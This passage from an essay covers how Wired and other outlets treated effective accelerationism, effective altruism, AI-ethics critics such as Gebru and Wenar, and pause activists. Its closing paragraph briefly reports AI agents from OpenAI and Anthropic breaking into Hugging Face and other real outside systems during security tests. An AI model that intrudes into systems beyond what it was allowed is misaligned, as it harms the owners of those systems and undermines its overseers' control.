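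The large savings are still promises. OODA Loop's *Extropic Unveils Thermodynamic AI Chips to Combat the Industry's Energy Crisis* repeats the promise of chips thousands of times more efficient than current graphics chips, and Times of AI's headline has the figure of 10,000. Even if the chip achieves this on sampling, the saving for a whole system depends on the share s of its energy that goes on work the chip can take over:

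overall saving = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/10,000)

If the chip takes on work that accounts for 90% of the energy used, the whole system becomes about ten times more efficient, which would still be remarkable. OODA Loop cites a projection that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 183 in 2024.

Verdon measures civilisation by how much energy it uses, but he sells chips that use less. The chips may still raise total energy use if they make computing cheaper and people do much more of it, which he would presumably welcome.

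Wired also published a profile of Verdon in 2025. Its text was unavailable, so nothing here draws on it.

### How other outlets covered the movement

Lichfield replied before most of the press had noticed e/acc. Business Insider reported on its popularity among investors in July 2023, and The Information called the movement a cult in an October headline. Four large outlets covered it within ten days in December, shortly after the crisis at OpenAI made the argument over the speed of AI development front-page news.

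Forbes identified Verdon. Ellen Huet wrote in Bloomberg that some of the movement's ideas were "deeply unsettling", especially Verdon's suggestion that natural selection could lead AI to replace us. Mother Jones focused on money. It described a belief that profit-driven innovation is both morally good and inevitable, and traced that belief to an older ideology that it said had "suffused early issues of Wired". Roose's *The Automation Race*, for the New York Times, reported from a party in a San Francisco nightclub, where the musician Grimes played to a mostly young and mostly male crowd of hundreds.

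| Date | Outlet and author | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2023 | Wired, Gideon Lichfield | Opinion | Andreessen's June essay |
| 28 July 2023 | Business Insider, Hasan Chowdhury | News | E/acc among investors |
| 7 October 2023 | The Information, Margaux MacColl | Feature | The movement |
| 1 December 2023 | Forbes, Emily Baker-White | Investigation | Verdon's identity |
| 6 December 2023 | Bloomberg, Ellen Huet | Newsletter | The movement's ideas |
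| 6 December 2023 | Mother Jones, Ali Breland | Feature | E/acc and profit |
| 10 December 2023 | New York Times, Kevin Roose | Feature | The social scene |
| 2025 | WIRED, "Uncanny Valley" | Podcast | Andreessen's politics |
| 2025 | Wired, author unconfirmed | News | Extropic's chips |
| 2025 | Wired, author unconfirmed | Profile | Verdon |

Wired therefore covered Andreessen's argument about AI early but, as far as independent sources show, covered Verdon late. It also covered Andreessen's politics later than others did, since the New York Times Magazine had described his move to Trump in October 2024. None of the Wired pieces in the table, except possibly the profile, is mainly a report on the movement.

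Wikipedia's article on effective accelerationism, as it stood on 1 December 2026, cites none of these Wired pieces. This is weak evidence that Wired had little influence. Wikipedia's volunteers cite a source to support a particular sentence, and once they have one they don't need another. For an article about the movement's origins and beliefs, the 2023 reports that described them are more useful than a podcast about Andreessen's politics or a story about chips. A citation wouldn't be strong evidence of influence either. Wikipedia's separate article on the manifesto cites Lichfield's reply, but only to support a sentence about an essay on infrastructure that Andreessen wrote in 2020.

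## How did Wired treat people who warn about AI?

Wired published two guest essays attacking effective altruism, one by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in November 2022 and one by the philosopher Leif Wenar in March 2024. The essays pleased some accelerationists, but Gebru wrote about a race to build harmful AI, and Wenar wrote largely about foreign aid. In June 2023, one of Wired's reporters profiled a protest group that fears human extinction.

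### Three sides, not two

Accelerationists faced at least two groups of critics, who disagreed with each other. People who worried about existential risk wanted to slow or stop the most powerful systems, while AI ethics critics such as Gebru thought talk of extinction distracted the public from harms that companies were already causing.

An open letter in March 2023 showed how far apart the two groups of critics were. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Gebru called the letter fearmongering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, also objected to it because he wanted a much more drastic halt, backed by a willingness to bomb data centres that violated it. Pirate Wires (2023), a newsletter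 hostile to both critics, mistakenly treated them as rival zealots in a single campaign against AI, as did Andreessen in his manifesto.

### Gebru on safety and the race to build AI

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) appeared soon after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most famous donor. Gebru, a former Google employee, complained that journalists were examining the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried but paying less attention to its influence on AI research. She described effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. Her main charge was that their ideology now drove the field's research agenda and was creating a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'".

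People who fear AI could plausibly end up speeding it up. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable, and that careless people might build it first, has a reason to start a careful company and build it before they do. That company then needs money and customers, and its rivals have one more competitor to beat. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with promises about safety and became leading developers.

The movement had money to spend on research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave $80 million in 2021 to the study of risks from advanced AI, according to Georgetown University's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*. It gave $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Grants on this scale can change what researchers work on, but they don't show that the results benefit anyone's investments.

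One reader on a forum for effective altruists agreed with Gebru about present harms and said they wouldn't miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use. But the reader thought she was wrong to infer that safety research serves investors' financial interests from the fact that some AI investors have funded it. This is a good reply, because someone can own shares in an AI company and sincerely fear what it is building, and researchers can reach conclusions that their funders dislike.

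The reply addresses only motives, but safety research could feed a race even if everyone involved were sincere. One could test whether investors have captured the research by checking whether they stopped funding people whose findings hurt their companies, and whether the researchers they paid ever recommended expensive restrictions. Whether safety work speeds up AI is a separate question, which depends on how much later the same products would have arrived without it. Gebru has some support on this point, because safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which also made chatbots much more useful to customers. But companies had strong commercial reasons to improve their chatbots anyway, so it's hard to say how much time the safety researchers saved them.

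### Wenar on aid

Wenar, who teaches philosophy at Stanford, published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" around the time a court sentenced Bankman-Fried. Much of the essay concerns GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good it thinks they do per dollar. Wenar argues that aid does harm as well as good, and that GiveWell tells donors far more about the good. He wants GiveWell's front page to show the number of deaths it believes it has caused beside the number of lives it thinks it has saved.

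Wenar says that giving to aid can be admirable, and compares it to prescribing a drug with known side effects, in a passage that a reader quoted beneath John Q's *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (2024). Wenar doesn't say that all aid fails.

Among his examples are bed nets, which some families use for fishing. This does happen, and John Q corrected his own post after a reader pointed him to the evidence. But Andreessen had already made the same complaint about nets, and Dylan Matthews had answered it in Vox earlier in 2024. Researchers usually test nets by giving them to some villages and not to others, then comparing deaths in the two groups. Suppose a share u of families use their nets properly, and doing so cuts child deaths by a fraction e. The researchers will then measure roughly

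effect = u × e

because they count everyone in the villages that received nets, including families who went fishing with theirs. In one Kenyan trial, families used only about 66% of the nets as intended. A review of five randomized studies still found that nets cut child deaths by 17%, and nobody needs to lower that figure again to allow for misuse.

These trials didn't measure damage to fish stocks. GiveWell left it out of its model because it expected the effect to be very small. Wenar says researchers have since published more on the subject and that GiveWell should have responded. He may be right, but the damage would have to be enormous to outweigh the children's lives.

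Another of Wenar's examples is more shocking. GiveWell's report on a vaccination charity mentions a robber who, in search of the charity's cash, murdered two people and abducted two children. GiveWell's calculations leave those deaths out. One reader gave the charity's cost per life saved as $4,559. At that price, $100,000 saves about 22 lives. If we assume, very pessimistically, that every $100,000 also leads to two killings, the cost per life saved on balance is

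$100,000 / (100,000/4,559 − 2) ≈ $5,016

This is about 10% worse, and the charity would still be a remarkable bargain. It also seems unfair to put all the blame for a robber's crime on a charity in a violent area. Wenar is right that donors should be able to find out about such things, but he learned about this one from GiveWell.

Wired asked GiveWell for comment on the essay. GiveWell later published a lightly edited version of its reply and said that parts of the essay were misleading or inaccurate. It added that it considers side effects in its research, and that most if not all of Wenar's information was already on its website.

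### How philosophers replied

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, wrote one of the most careful replies to Wenar's essay. According to Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Pettigrew finds two arguments in the essay: that good charities also have bad effects, and that nobody can be sure what the effects will be. Pettigrew accepts that aid does some harm but thinks neither argument is a reason to abandon effective altruism. Wenar ends by describing a friend who surfs in Indonesia and helps people he knows there. Pettigrew objects that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so if people helped only those they knew, the poorest would get very little.

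John Q has a simple calculation that supports Pettigrew. Rich countries have given Africa nearly a trillion dollars in aid since colonial rule ended. If that money did nothing but raise life expectancy by one year, it added at least a billion years of life, at no more than about $1,000 each. In rich countries, an extra year typically costs $50,000 or more.

Schliesser is less convinced by Pettigrew. He thinks GiveWell probably does more good than harm but isn't sure about the wider movement, which backed Bankman-Fried and encouraged people to take lucrative jobs so they could donate more. He also points out that South Korea became rich within a generation, and that foreign charity wasn't a main reason. He would like effective altruists to think more about trade, political institutions and past injustice. This seems a better criticism than the one about fishing nets, though a donor with a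 few thousand dollars can buy a lot of nets and can't do much to reform a government.

Leif Wenar also proposes a test for anyone making a big decision that might hurt strangers. They should look at someone they love and say they would still go ahead if that person were one of the people hurt. A critic replying to Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs*, which he later shared with the movement, objected that the test ignores the people who suffer if we do nothing, and argued that a donor who decides against buying bed nets should have to imagine a loved one dying of malaria.

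### What this implies about AI

Very little of this bears on whether AI is dangerous. Someone could accept everything Wenar says about aid and still worry about AI. Effective altruism has several separate roots. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement to Peter Singer's ethics of giving, Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and early research on the long-term effects of AI.

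As the podcast Philosophically Speaking notes, Wenar also criticises the movement's views about the future. His most relevant complaint is that effective altruists give precise numbers based on weak evidence. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that a $3,000 donation to a climate lobbying group could prevent 3,000 tonnes of carbon emissions. According to Wenar, the figure came from interviews with the group, its funders and others, and from a lot of guesswork. Even a defender of the organisation behind the estimate agreed that MacAskill shouldn't have used it as his main evidence.

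This complaint applies more strongly to AI, because researchers can't test human extinction in trials the way they test bed nets. That is a reason to distrust precise probabilities of an AI catastrophe. But an uncertain risk isn't necessarily small, and accelerationists who are confident that things will go well have no better evidence.

Verdon nevertheless treated the essay as a victory. According to *Geoffrey Miller's Quick takes*, he linked to it on X and wrote "It's over. We won". Miller, who thinks Wenar was deliberately misleading, presumed that Verdon was celebrating a defeat for people who want to slow AI down. If so, Verdon had won very little, because many people worry about AI for reasons that don't depend on GiveWell's estimates. In May 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They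 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of several AI companies.

### Against both movements

Many people who dislike effective altruism dislike effective accelerationism at least as much. In November 2023, shortly after the crisis at OpenAI, the technology writer Molly White attacked both in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed. She thinks each philosophy lets its followers justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a well-paid job at a weapons company and promise to donate the salary, and an accelerationist can ignore the harm a product does because the product might lead to something that saves lives.

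White also argues that both movements assume extremely powerful AI is coming soon. One side says it may kill everyone, and the other says it may cure every disease. Both leave little room to discuss badly paid data workers, biased algorithms or the rights of artists. This suits the companies that profit from AI. She says journalists who describe the debate as a contest between the two movements have fallen into a trap, and she recommends listening to researchers such as Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender.

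White is right that rejecting one movement doesn't commit anyone to the other. Her evidence about motives is weaker. She mentions the £15 million that effective altruists spent on an Oxford manor for conferences and the three mansions that Andreessen bought in Malibu, but admits that some effective altruists live modestly and give a lot away. Being rich also doesn't make someone wrong about AI. She describes AGI as "truly sentient", though a system wouldn't need feelings to be dangerous. Governments can deal with biased algorithms and prepare for worse dangers at the same time, as they do with air pollution and nuclear weapons.

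### Wired's own reporting

Gebru and Wenar were outside contributors, so their essays show which arguments Wired was willing to print but not what its reporters believed. Lichfield's reply to Andreessen was also an opinion piece, though it came from the magazine's editor.

*Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction* (Meaker, 2023) is a clear example of Wired's news reporting on the subject. It had appeared by 30 June 2023, a month after the experts' statement. Morgan Meaker met Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur who had founded Pause AI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May, to ask what he and his followers feared. In the introduction to the audio version, Wired concedes that extinction by AI "sounds extreme" but adds that the idea is gaining support around the world. That introduction is much more open-minded than calling the subject a cult or a moral panic, as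 Andreessen had done a few weeks before.

PauseAI wants governments to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems and set up an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers could then train such systems only if they could guarantee safety. The group includes Wired's article in its list of press coverage, which suggests it didn't mind the article, though campaigners often list whatever publicity they get.

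One article isn't enough to show how Wired's newsroom treated these warnings over three years. The protests continued after Meaker's report. In February 2024, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office to oppose AGI and the company's work with the military, and VentureBeat covered the protest. Another group, Stop AI, formed that year to demand a ban on AGI, and police arrested some of its members for blocking OpenAI's doors.

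In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during separate tests. These incidents make it much harder to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI as untestable speculation, as Andreessen did in 2023, though they don't show that AI will cause extinction.
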